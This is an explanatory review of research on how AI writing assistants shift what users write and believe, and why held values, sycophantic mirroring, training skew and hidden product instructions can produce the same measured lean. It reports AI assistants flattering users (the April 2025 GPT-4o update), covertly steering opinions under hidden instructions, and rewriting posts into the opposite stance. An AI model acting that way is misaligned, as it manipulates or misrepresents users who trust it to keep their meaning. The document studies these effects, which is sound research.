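# Inferring an AI assistant's values from its effects on users, and why different causes can look the same

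## How an assistant's values might be inferred from its users' writing

An AI writing assistant drafts, completes or rewrites text. Most run on a large language model, a program that developers first train on a huge body of text to predict which words come next, then train further to follow instructions. People use them for job applications, work emails, school essays and political posts. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, put the number of users in the hundreds of millions.

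Text that people write with an assistant often differs, in a consistent direction, from what they would have written alone. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that when several language models edited posts and arguments on contested topics, the edits nudged the texts in favour of gun control and against atheism. Such a shift is a downstream effect, meaning a measurable difference in what users write or believe that comes from using the assistant. A model's values might be inferred from these effects. If its edits make posts more favourable to gun control, for example, the model may itself favour gun control.

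Inferring an assistant's values from its users' writing would be useful because outsiders can easily collect finished text but seldom know how a company trained its model or which instructions its product adds. However, a model with no preference about gun control could affect users' writing in the same way as a model that has one.

### From the model to the finished text

Several steps separate a model's dispositions from the words a user publishes. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) shows these steps unusually clearly because the researchers built every step themselves. Participants wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, with suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI that had whatever tendencies its training had given it. The researchers' software added an instruction, hidden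 from the writer, asking the model to explain why social media is good (or, for other participants, bad). When a writer paused for three quarters of a second, the software sent the text and the hidden instruction to the model and showed a suggested continuation in grey. The writer could accept it word by word, ask for another, or keep typing.

The model's dispositions and the product's instructions shape a suggestion, and the user then accepts some, all or none of it in producing the finished text. Each step can change which side the text favors and how strongly. In early trials of the hidden instruction, the suggestions took the intended side until a participant argued strongly for the other, and then they switched to the participant's side. Jakesch and colleagues had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep the suggestions on the intended side.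 The suggestions therefore depended on the model, the product and the user even before the user accepted any of them.

How much of a model's text users keep varies a great deal with the form of the assistance. Participants in that experiment wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions and took only 11.5% whole from the model. Röttger and colleagues instead gave writers a complete paragraph and told them to edit it until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed it only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to the paragraph they had written themselves. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the same tendency in a model would plausibly affect users' writing much more in the second setting.

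An observer who also has the user's original draft can infer more about the assistant's values than one who has only the finished text. Tsirtsis and colleagues treat the assistant as a transformation that takes an original opinion *x* and returns an expressed opinion *y*, both on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and they measure the bias as *y* − *x*. They then estimate the average bias while adjusting for which side the author started on, which keeps users' own opinions from being mistaken for the assistant's. The change from *x* to *y* still has at least four possible causes, which this estimate does not separate.

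### Four causes of the same lean

Suppose a town proposes to close its high street to cars. A resident drafts a letter to the council and asks an assistant to polish it. The polished letter is more favourable to the closure than her draft.

One explanation is that the model holds a value, defined here as a consistent disposition to favour some outcome across users, wordings, tasks and products. If so, the assistant will also make letters from people who oppose the closure warmer, show the same lean when asked to summarise the plans, and do both in any app that runs the model. This definition covers only behaviour, not whether the model feels or wants anything.

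The working definition is also stricter than some others in use. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied 308,210 conversations with Claude, an assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They defined a value as any normative consideration that appeared to influence a reply to a subjective question. By that definition, "healthy boundaries" is one of Claude's values, though it appears disproportionately in relationship advice. A smaller group of values, including helpfulness, thoroughness and clarity, stayed fairly stable across contexts, and the researchers connect these to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's view that true values transcend particular actions and situations. The working definition follows Schwartz's view, so a lean that appears only for one kind of user or in one app is a real effect but not a held value.

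The second candidate is mirroring, also known as sycophancy, in which the model adapts to the views it attributes to the user. The resident mentioned that she cycles to work, so the model made her letter warmer towards the closure. It would have made a shopkeeper's letter colder if he had complained about lost parking. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines the behaviour as matching a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. In a letter of opinion there may be no truth at stake, which makes it harder to tell flattery from good service. Huang and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They found that 20.1% of supportive replies to users who had expressed a value expressed the same value back, and left open whether this was appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy.

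Training skew is a lean that the model absorbed from the text it learned from, or from the judgments of the people who rated its answers during training. A lean could arise because most of the training text about street closures came from planners and cycling campaigners, or because the raters liked upbeat letters. The two sources can be hard to tell apart, because developers commonly use the ratings to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which outputs people prefer and then guides the assistant's training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences in the values that reward models favour to the base models they were built on, which had learned only to continue text. The researchers also trained their own reward models on different base models, controlling for the source and amount of preference data, and the inherited differences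 persisted, which suggests that the same ratings can produce different leans.

The last candidate is an interface default, meaning anything set by the product rather than by the model or the user. The app's maker may have written "be positive about local projects" into the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request. Or the app may always list its most favourable suggestion first. In a different app, the same model would have left the resident's letter unchanged. The hidden instruction in the social media experiment was a deliberately strong interface default.

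These causes can act together, and one can produce another. Sharma and colleagues found that people comparing two answers are more likely to prefer the one that matches a user's views, so training on those preferences can produce mirroring. The size of this effect is uncertain. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reexamined three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. It concludes that preference data favor agreement in some cases, depending on the topic and how the raters did their work.

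A well-known case of mirroring had at least two causes. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, to the point of validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to the news site The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's explanation, a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main training signal, and ChatGPT's new memory feature made the result worse. The remedies announced in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* included changes to both the training techniques and the system prompts.

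### Too little data, or data of the wrong kind

Someone who sees the warmer letter and has four explanations for it faces what philosophers of science call underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits two or more explanations equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. An observer who knows only this can rule out six oranges, but cannot decide between one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. The entry also distinguishes transient underdetermination, where the evidence gathered so far does not settle the matter, from permanent underdetermination, where even all possible evidence would not.

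Economists approach the same problem through identification. Evidence identifies a cause when, together with stated assumptions, it is consistent with only one explanation. Manski (2024), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces the idea to a 1949 paper by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who proposed a thought experiment in which an observer has unlimited data of the kind being collected and so knows the full probability distribution behind them. Any uncertainty that would remain even then is a problem of identification, and the rest is a problem of statistics.

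Statistical problems shrink as the sample grows, but an identification problem does not shrink with more data of the same kind. According to Manski, the only ways to ease it are to make stronger assumptions or collect a different kind of data. In the shopping bill example, a thousand more copies of the receipt would not help, but finding that the bag holds eight pieces of fruit would show that two are oranges and six are apples.

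### An invented example

The numbers here are invented. An observer scores letters about the street closure from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly in favour). Of the assistant's users, 80% already support the closure and 20% oppose it. The observer compares drafts with finished letters and finds that the assistant raises the score by 6 points on average.

If the model values car-free streets and that value affects every user's letter equally, each letter moves by +6. A training skew of the same strength has the same effect, and so does a product instruction, but only inside the product. Mirroring moves supporters' letters by +10 and opponents' letters by −10. Because 80% of the letters come from supporters, the average shift is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, which is also +6.

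| Sole cause of the shift | All users | Supporters (80%) | Opponents (20%) | All users, without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held value | +6 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Mirroring | +6 | +10 | −10 | +6 |
| Training skew | +6 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Product instruction | +6 | +6 | +6 | 0 |

So far the observer has only the first column of numbers, which is the same in every row. With a larger sample, the observer could measure the average shift of +6 more precisely but would learn nothing more about its cause. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average is 2 points with 100 letters and 0.2 points with 10,000.

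Splitting the users by their prior view reveals mirroring. The other three causes produce a directional shift, which moves all users' text towards the same side of the issue. Mirroring produces a polarising shift, which moves each user's text further towards the side the user already took. It looks directional here only because one camp is so much larger. If a share *s* of users supports the proposal and mirroring moves each letter by *m* points, the average shift is *m*(2*s* − 1). The same assistant would show an average shift of zero in an evenly divided town and −6 points in a town where 80% opposed the closure, where the observer might conclude that the model favours cars.

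Removing the product's instruction, a test called an ablation, shows whether the instruction caused the shift. If the shift drops from +6 to 0, the instruction was responsible, at least in combination with a model that follows it.

The same two comparisons can separate the causes when several act at once, provided their effects add. Let *p* be the push from the instruction, *m* the strength of the mirroring, and *c* any remaining push shared by everyone. Supporters then move by *c* + *p* + *m* and opponents by *c* + *p* − *m*. Half the difference between the groups gives *m*, half their sum gives *c* + *p*, and the drop after the ablation gives *p*. If supporters move by +8 and opponents by −2, the overall average in this town is still +6. If the ablation lowers both groups' figures by 1, then mirroring contributes 5 points, the instruction 1 and the common push 2.

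The calculation is less reliable with real users, because supporters and opponents accept suggestions at different rates. Jakesch and colleagues found that writers accepted more suggestions from a model that probably shared their view. Suppose a model has only a held value, and its suggestions would raise every letter's score by 10 points if fully accepted. If supporters accept 70% of that push and opponents 20%, supporters move by +7 and opponents by +2, and the average is again +6. The formula would attribute 2.5 points to mirroring, even though the model treated everyone identically. Scoring the suggestions before anyone accepts them would correct this error. Checking the sign of the opponents' shift would partly correct it too, because uneven acceptance can shrink that shift but cannot make it negative.

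The split also requires knowing what users thought beforehand, which is difficult. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for participants' opinions before the writing task, since people who have just stated a view may feel bound to it. They asked afterwards what participants had thought before, and found that the assistant had shifted those recollections by 14% of a standard deviation. The ablation assumes that deleting the instruction changes nothing else, such as the length of the suggestions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued more generally in the early twentieth century that an experiment tests a hypothesis only together with the background beliefs that went into it.

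Even if all the assumptions hold, the rows for held value and training skew match in every column. Both are part of *c* in the algebra, and further splitting by prior view or deleting instructions will not separate them. The theory of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour has formal counterparts to this problem. It arises partly from the definitions. "Held value" describes how widely a lean persists and "training skew" describes where it came from, so a single lean might be both, though whether a skew can amount to a value is disputed. The observer in the example has also tested only one proposal, one kind of letter and one model in one app. A remaining push of +6 might disappear if someone rewords the request or asks about a different street, in which case it would not be a held value, whatever its origin.

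## Experiments in which the assistant was given an opinion

Researchers can avoid guessing at the cause of an assistant's lean by creating the lean themselves. They instruct a model to favour one side of an issue, randomly assign people to write with or without it, and compare what the groups write and believe afterwards. Because the lean comes from these instructions, it is an interface default, and the experiments show how far a product's instructions can influence its users.

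### One model, two opposite instructions

Later work followed the pattern of the social media experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. They recruited 1,506 adults in the United States and asked each to answer a mock Reddit post in at least five sentences. A control group of 507 wrote without help, 508 used the assistant with the favourable hidden instruction, and 491 used the one with the critical instruction. A separate group of 500 people then marked whether each sentence in the posts argued that social media is good, bad, both or neither.

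The hidden instructions mostly worked. Judges placed 86% of the complete sentences that the model suggested on the intended side, but only 62% of the sentences that a participant began and the model finished.

People who wrote alone were slightly critical of social media. In 38% of their sentences they argued that it is bad, and in 28% that it is good. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as this group to argue that it is good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation, in the intended direction.

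Paid participants might accept suggestions just to finish sooner, and haste played a part in the shift. The shift was 0.38 among people who spent less than 160 seconds on their post, but it was still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, which is ample time to write five sentences.

The assistants also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the writing task, 35% of the control group said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who used the favourable assistant. The critical assistant moved answers the other way by a similar amount. Both effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation, less than half the effect on the posts. Someone who reads only the finished text could therefore overestimate how far its writer's opinion has moved.

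Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who probably shared the assistant's opinion thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Of those who probably disagreed, 30% thought so, and more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Most people in each group did not think the assistant had affected their argument. Asking users is therefore a poor way to find out whether an assistant is slanted.

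Both assistants ran on GPT-3 and differed only in their instructions, so any opinions GPT-3 learned in training cannot explain why one group moved up and the other down. Neither assistant's lean was a held value under the working definition, because a held value would have persisted when the instruction changed.

### School tests, fracking and the death penalty

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work to other issues in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026. Four of its six authors had worked on the social media experiment. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 participants in total.

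In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education. Some had autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. Afterwards, these writers' opinions were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side on a five-point scale than the control group's. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. That comparison is weaker than the main one because people who accept nothing are not a random subset. But in the social media experiment, writers accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with them. A similar pattern here would have made the shift in this subgroup look smaller.

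The other experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4, a more advanced model. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and the researchers instructed the assistant to lean liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant answering whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view," and the assistant completed the sentence by saying it should be, because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

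The researchers had asked these participants for their opinions weeks before the writing task, so the assistant could not have influenced those answers. Participants who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, while the control group's opinions did not change.

The second experiment also tested whether telling people about the bias would protect them. Some participants received a warning before they wrote, and others received an explanation straight afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in opinion. The team had expected the warnings to help, partly because similar ones have worked against misinformation and partly because users often missed the bias. About three-quarters of those who wrote with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Since people who knew about the bias shifted as far as people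 who did not, ignorance of it is unlikely to be the main reason the suggestions change opinions.

Warnings help in some other tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified items with the help of a system that made systematic mistakes. In two of them, warned participants followed the biased recommendations less often. In the third, warned participants still followed wrong suggestions while the system was assisting them, but they were less likely to repeat its mistakes when they later worked alone. A wary person can check a classification because it has a right answer, whereas a warning that a source is biased gives a writer no reason to think that its argument against the death penalty is false.

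Both experiments measured opinions only over the short term. Dolan notes that it is unclear whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use.

### How a suggestion gets into the text

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied the writing process to find out why someone who accepts no suggestions might still change their mind. They had 19 people write about social media with an assistant that had been given an opinion. Immediately after each session, they played it back to the writer, pausing to ask what the writer had been thinking. They also reanalysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 social media experiment, so their figures add detail to that experiment but are not an independent replication of it.

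Suggestions appeared at the cursor when a writer paused, often to think, and were hard to ignore. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The logs are consistent with this. On average, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without one. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds per session. In a simulation of when the control group would have seen suggestions, the total was 72 seconds, which implies that assisted writers spent roughly 40 extra seconds reading and judging suggestions.

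Writers mostly judged a suggestion by whether they agreed with it, and many were easily satisfied. Some accepted anything that did not contradict what they had planned to say. One participant had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". This writer found every sentence acceptable, but the text still leaned towards the assistant's opinion because the assistant offered points from only one side. Two others came to trust the suggestions enough to accept some without reading them to the end.

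Writers then made the accepted text their own by shortening it, changing words or adding examples from their lives. One accepted the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society", deleted "overall" because they were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms, and explained the remaining claim from personal experience. Such editing often changes the wording but not the framing. It also helps explain why participants felt in control. They could reject or revise any suggestion, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested.

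Even rejected suggestions could affect the text. Two participants who disliked the suggestions they read began arguing against them, so the assistant had set their topic without persuading them. Counting only the words a writer accepted would miss this influence.

In the session logs for the group with the critical assistant, addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the final text. Passages on that topic that participants typed themselves made up 7.5%. Across all topics, seeing at least one suggestion on a topic roughly quadrupled the odds that it appeared in the post, and multiplied the odds that the writer personally typed something about it by 1.65.

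These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence. The model continues whatever the writer has begun, so a person already writing about addiction will receive more suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not strictly causal. Their comparison between the randomly assigned groups is firmer evidence. Compared with the control group, people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections, friends and family.

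It is less clear how writing something changes what a person believes. The assistant might supply good arguments that the writer had not thought of. Jakesch and colleagues thought this could explain only part of the effect, because persuasion by argument should build up gradually, and the posts in their experiment already differed in the first sentence. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her team's experiments could not pinpoint the mechanism either. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written, infer their opinion from it, or merely have one side's arguments fresher in mind when they take the survey.

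### The same arguments in another form

If interruption and placement matter, the same content should have a different effect when it arrives another way. Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues tested this in the experiment on standardized testing. A third group had no autocomplete and instead read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. The interactive suggestions shifted opinions more than the list did, which also counts against the idea that new information explains the whole effect.

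Both groups encountered the same planted opinion, and the size of the shift depended on how the product delivered it. An observer who saw only the two shifts might wrongly conclude that one group had used a model more strongly committed to standardized testing.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) compared two kinds of AI suggestion, complete answers and outlines. The 47 participants read a short story by O. Henry and did two writing tasks about it, one with a suggestion and one without. The suggestion for the analytical task was a full answer, and the suggestion for the creative task was a set of key points and a proposed structure. The researchers measured how closely each response resembled the suggestion for that task. They used responses from participants who had not seen the suggestion as a baseline, since any two texts about the same story will have something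 in common.

| Resemblance to the suggestion | Full answer, not shown | Full answer, shown | Outline, not shown | Outline, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.104 | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Structure | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Meaning | 0.670 | 0.707 | 0.615 | 0.643 |
| Sentiment | 0.070 | 0.147 | 0.011 | 0.036 |

Seeing the full answer made people's responses significantly closer to it in words, structure and sentiment. Seeing the outline made a significant difference only to sentiment. Welzel and Vincent conclude that the format of the help was the clearest influence on how much of it people adopted. Their design cannot establish this, because people saw full answers only in the analytical task and outlines only in the creative one, so the difference may come from the task. The study is also small, and they treat its statistical tests as exploratory.

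Of the 37 participants who said they had used the suggestion, 22 had seen the outline and only 15 the full answer, although roughly equal numbers had been assigned to each. Most said they took direction from the suggestion, and fewer mentioned its wording. An outline may give people ideas that measures of shared words and structure barely detect. If so, the table understates the outline's influence.

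### Brainstorming with a partner of fixed views

Values planted in an assistant can also reach users through conversation. *Exploring the Impact of AI Value Alignment in Collaborative Ideation* (Guo, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) reports an experiment in which 180 people proposed solutions to practical problems, once alone and once after chatting with an assistant built on GPT-4. Each person first rated their own position on one subject (economics, automation or workplace hierarchy) from 0 ("con") to 10 ("pro"), then worked on problems about that subject.

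The researchers gave each assistant a short instruction. In the automation task, for example, they told the "pro" assistant to support automation for its efficiency, the "con" assistant to value job retention and meaningful human work, and the "neutral" assistant to see the benefits and drawbacks of both positions. After the chat, participants wrote up their solution in at least four sentences, and GPT-4 scored the values in it on the same scale from 0 to 10.

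Solutions averaged 7.49 when people wrote them after talking to the "pro" assistant and 3.65 after the "con" assistant. Solutions averaged 5.51 with the neutral assistant and 5.91 when people worked alone, but the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. Using GPT-4 to grade text that people wrote with GPT-4 obviously risks error. Three human raters checked half of the answers on economics, and their scores correlated with GPT-4's at about 0.84.

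Guo and colleagues also observed a trend for the planted value to come through more strongly when the participant already shared it. Where the person and the assistant agreed, this would look like polarisation. An observer might suspect that the assistant was mirroring the person, although the researchers had fixed the model's position before the conversation began.

GPT-4 supplied the scores, so they show that the assistants' values were present in the solutions, not that participants noticed them. Participants' ratings of their ideas and of the assistant did not differ significantly depending on whether it shared their values. Those with an opposed assistant reported more difficulty and frustration, but a person can find a conversation difficult without recognising the other side's values, let alone noticing them in their own answer. People also felt less ownership of ideas they had developed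 with an assistant than of ideas they had developed alone, whatever the assistant's values.

### An assistant without instructions

These experiments show that an assistant can affect users' writing and beliefs without holding a corresponding value. A hidden instruction is enough to make an assistant lean toward one view. Training might also be enough, and the researchers did not compare the two, so the experiments do not show whether the leans of ordinary assistants come from hidden instructions.

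The social media experiment had no group whose assistant ran without an instruction, so it did not directly measure GPT-3's own tendency. That tendency can be calculated from the other groups if we assume that the instruction's push *p* and the push *c* that both assistants shared add together, as in the street-closure example. The favourable assistant moved posts by *c* + *p* = 0.29 and the critical one by *c* − *p* = −0.29, which gives *p* = 0.29 and *c* = 0. But the assumption may not hold, because an instruction that puts 86% of complete suggestions on one side leaves little room for any tendency of the model's own to show.

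The neutral assistant in the brainstorming study comes closer to providing the missing comparison, but its neutrality also came from an instruction. The study had about 60 people in each condition and their scores varied widely, so it could easily have missed a real one-point difference between people who used the neutral assistant and people who worked alone.

The sizes of these effects also don't carry over to ordinary assistants. Without a deliberately strong instruction like the one in the social media experiment, an assistant may lean less, or lean in different directions on different questions. Writers do accept distortions that nobody introduced on purpose, and researchers have found a product instruction in at least one deployed feature, so both kinds of cause are real.

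The way people take up suggestions probably does carry over. A writer who pauses and reads that social media harms teenagers responds to that sentence and can't see why the model produced it. The same sentence, shown at the same moment, would have the same effect whether it came from a value the model holds, a skew in its training or a line in a system prompt.

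## AI edits to social media posts, and X's "Explain this post"

An AI assistant's output may favor one side even when nobody has told it to. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this by asking nine language models to write and improve social media posts while keeping the user's meaning. They also found that the output of "Explain this post", a feature of X (formerly Twitter), favored one side, and they traced this to one of X's own instructions.

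### Nine models and thirteen topics

The human texts came from two collections. One contains single sentences from the web that argue for or against eight topics, including gun control, the death penalty and nuclear energy. The other contains Twitter posts about atheism, feminism, climate change, abortion, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Abortion appears in both, so there are 13 topics in total.

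Each text is labeled with the side it takes. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) describes how most of the Twitter posts were labeled. At least eight people judged each post, and the researchers kept it only if 60% of the judges agreed. The judges could infer a side from indirect evidence, so a post calling Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate counts as opposed to Trump.

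The models drafted new posts from the web sentences and edited the Twitter posts. Their system prompt instructed them to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". The request had three wordings. For the Twitter posts, these were to improve the post, make it more engaging, or write a more polished version. Each model answered every combination of text and wording five times.

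The nine models were two each of Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, two from OpenAI and one from Mistral. Most are fairly small models that anyone can download, so the results may not apply to the largest assistants. The requests included no information about the user, so a model could mirror only the opinion in the text.

### Turning a post into a number

To measure a shift, the researchers needed a score for the opinion in each text. They used embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each topic they averaged the lists of all the human texts in favour, and separately those of all the texts against. A new text then gets a score according to which average it resembles more:

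*x* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*f* − *a*)/*T*))

Here *f* is the text's similarity to the average text in favour, *a* is its similarity to the average text against, and *T* is a constant that sets how sharply the score responds to the difference. A text equally similar to both gets 0.5. The researchers combined five such classifiers, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. The combination correctly classified 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the web sentences, but only 82% of the posts on feminism.

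The score measures how confidently the classifiers place a text on one side, which is not quite the same as how strong its opinion is. One Twitter user wrote, with the hashtag #feminist, that wanting a better world for everyone apparently "makes me ugly", which scored 0.704. Llama's smaller model rewrote this as a proud declaration that advocating for equality makes the writer beautiful, which scored 0.965. The new version is more emphatic, but it also drops the irony, so part of the increase may reflect only that the text was easier to classify.

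### Separating a common shift from mirroring

The bias of an edit is the new score minus the original, or 0.965 − 0.704 = 0.261 for the feminist post. Tsirtsis and colleagues then estimated an average bias for each model and topic with a regression, which in words is:

bias = *A* + *B* × (author's side) + effect of the text + effect of the request's wording + noise

The equation includes a term for the text because each model edited every post 15 times, and 15 versions of one post are not 15 independent pieces of evidence. It includes a term for the wording because edits made with the same one of the three requests are not independent either. The equation is easiest to interpret if supporters count as +1 and opponents as −1. *A* is then the midpoint between the average shifts of the two sides, and *B* is half the gap between them. In the street-closure example, *A* corresponds to the push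 that everyone shares and *B* to mirroring.

If a model only mirrored its users, and did so equally for both sides, supporters' posts would rise by as much as opponents' posts fell, and *A* would be zero. The effect of clearer writing would also mostly cancel out, since it makes both sides' texts easier to classify. But Google's gemma-3-12b-it had an average bias clearly different from zero on all six Twitter topics, with edits that moved posts in favour of five of them and against atheism.

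A nonzero average does not rule out mirroring, because a model might mirror one side more strongly. If supporters' posts moved by +0.12 and opponents' by −0.04, *A* would be +0.04 even though every post had moved towards its author's own side. But mirroring cannot explain why an opponent's post would become more favourable, and on feminism, most of gemma-3-12b-it's edits raised the score whichever side the author had taken.

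### Posts that changed sides

The researchers excluded edits that moved a post across 0.5 from the main analysis, reasoning that users would probably not publish a text that contradicts their views. This exclusion probably makes the estimated bias too small, since an opponent's post that starts at 0.3 can rise by only 0.2 before it is dropped. They counted these edits separately. For two topics, the table shows the percentage of edits to each side's posts that moved the post to the other side.

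| Model | Feminism: against → in favour | Feminism: in favour → against | Atheism: against → in favour | Atheism: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b-it | 60.8 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 19.3 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 51.0 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 10.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 59.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
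| Qwen3-32B | 35.7 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.0 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 18.8 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Simple classification errors are unlikely to produce a gap like 60.8% versus 0.4%. The errors would have to fall almost entirely on one side, and the classifiers got fewer than a fifth of the human-written posts on feminism wrong. But they might do worse on AI-written text if its polished style resembles the way one side writes. The researchers did not have people check the edited posts, which they list as a limitation.

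Some of the reversals are clear. The smaller Llama model rewrote a post tagged #AbortionIsMurder as a tribute to a strong woman, tagged #ProChoice. Others look like misread sarcasm. One Twitter user mocked the United Nations over summer ice with "SO ALARMING" and a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral replaced this with a sincere post about thinning Arctic ice, tagged #ClimateAction. If one side is more sarcastic than the other, a model that takes sarcasm literally will shift the average opinion, whatever its own leaning on the issue.

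### Why different models lean the same way

The models are also similar on topics other than feminism. Every model reversed the stance of 15% to 37% of its posts based on arguments against gun control, but under 3% of those based on arguments for it. On the death penalty, every model reversed 11% to 23% of supporters' arguments and under 3% of opponents'. The pattern is weaker for Donald Trump, with roughly similar rates of reversal in both directions.

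OpenAI's two models reversed far fewer anti-feminist posts than the Gemma models did. When the researchers excluded reversals, Qwen3-8B was largely unbiased on the Twitter topics, apart from a moderate bias in favour of feminism.

Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the similarity may reflect training on largely overlapping internet data. This is plausible and has some support from other work. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified the political content of several open models' training sets and found that all of them leaned left. The positions in the training sets also correlated strongly with the models' behaviour, and this was already true of most of the base models. The research on reward models described earlier also traced differences in values back to the base models.

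Other evidence points to the later stages of training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven base models with their chat versions, using multiple-choice questions in English, French and Chinese, and concludes that geopolitical bias enters during the later training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) followed one model, Olmo-3-7B, through its training stages and found mixed results. The first round of training on example answers roughly doubled the measured proportion of bias, to 35.8%, and two further rounds raised it to 46.2% and then 51.5%. Of the two kinds of bias the paper distinguishes, one stayed close to the level set in pretraining, while the other kept growing.

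These studies measured different biases in different ways, so they do not directly contradict each other. But they make it unsafe to infer that models behave similarly because they were trained on much of the same internet text. Developers also want similar things from an assistant, such as politeness and enthusiasm, and may train for them in similar ways. Part of the similarity could also come from the test, because all nine models edited the same posts under the same system prompt and the same classifiers scored the results.

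The most direct check would be to give the same posts to each base model and its finished version. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the researcher would have to prompt them with a few examples of edited posts, and the choice of examples could introduce a lean. If the base models leaned as much as the finished ones, overlapping training text would become the better explanation. Whether the lean also reflected a value the models hold would still depend on how widely it persisted.

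The study offers partial evidence that the lean persists. Results for drafting and improving were broadly similar, and a bias in favour of abortion appeared in both collections. But all the requests were for social media posts, and most of the tests used only one system prompt. A request to correct only the spelling might produce no lean.

### Stated opinions and edits

If a model's edits express its opinions, they should match its answers to direct questions. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model to write a statement about each topic and made the answer begin with "I believe that". They scored these statements with the same classifiers and compared the scores with the biases in the edits.

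Across the pairs of model and topic, the researchers found a moderate positive correlation between a model's stated opinion and the bias in its edits, so the opinion predicts the bias only loosely. They interpret this as the opinion influencing the edits, which is possible, but the same training could also have produced both without either affecting the other. The correlation is also less certain than it would be if all the pairs were independent, because some models resemble one another. Errors in either measurement would tend to make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

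Atheism was an exception to the pattern, because the models expressed a positive opinion of it when asked, yet most of them made posts less favourable to it when editing them. Gemma-3-12b-it rewrote a post claiming that Jesus was never real into one about how his story "continues to inspire and challenge us today", and the post's score fell from 0.757 to 0.108. An observer who inferred the model's opinion from that edit would conclude that it favours religion, which is the opposite of what they would conclude from asking it directly.

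The models' tendency to make posts warmer might explain this, although the researchers did not test the idea. People who tweet against atheism often do so by praising God or quoting scripture. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) reports that about 60% of the atheism tweets in this collection are positive in tone and 63% oppose atheism. Tweets on the other topics that Mohammad and colleagues labelled are mainly negative. A model that makes every post warmer would make posts about religion more devout and might turn complaints about feminism into praise.

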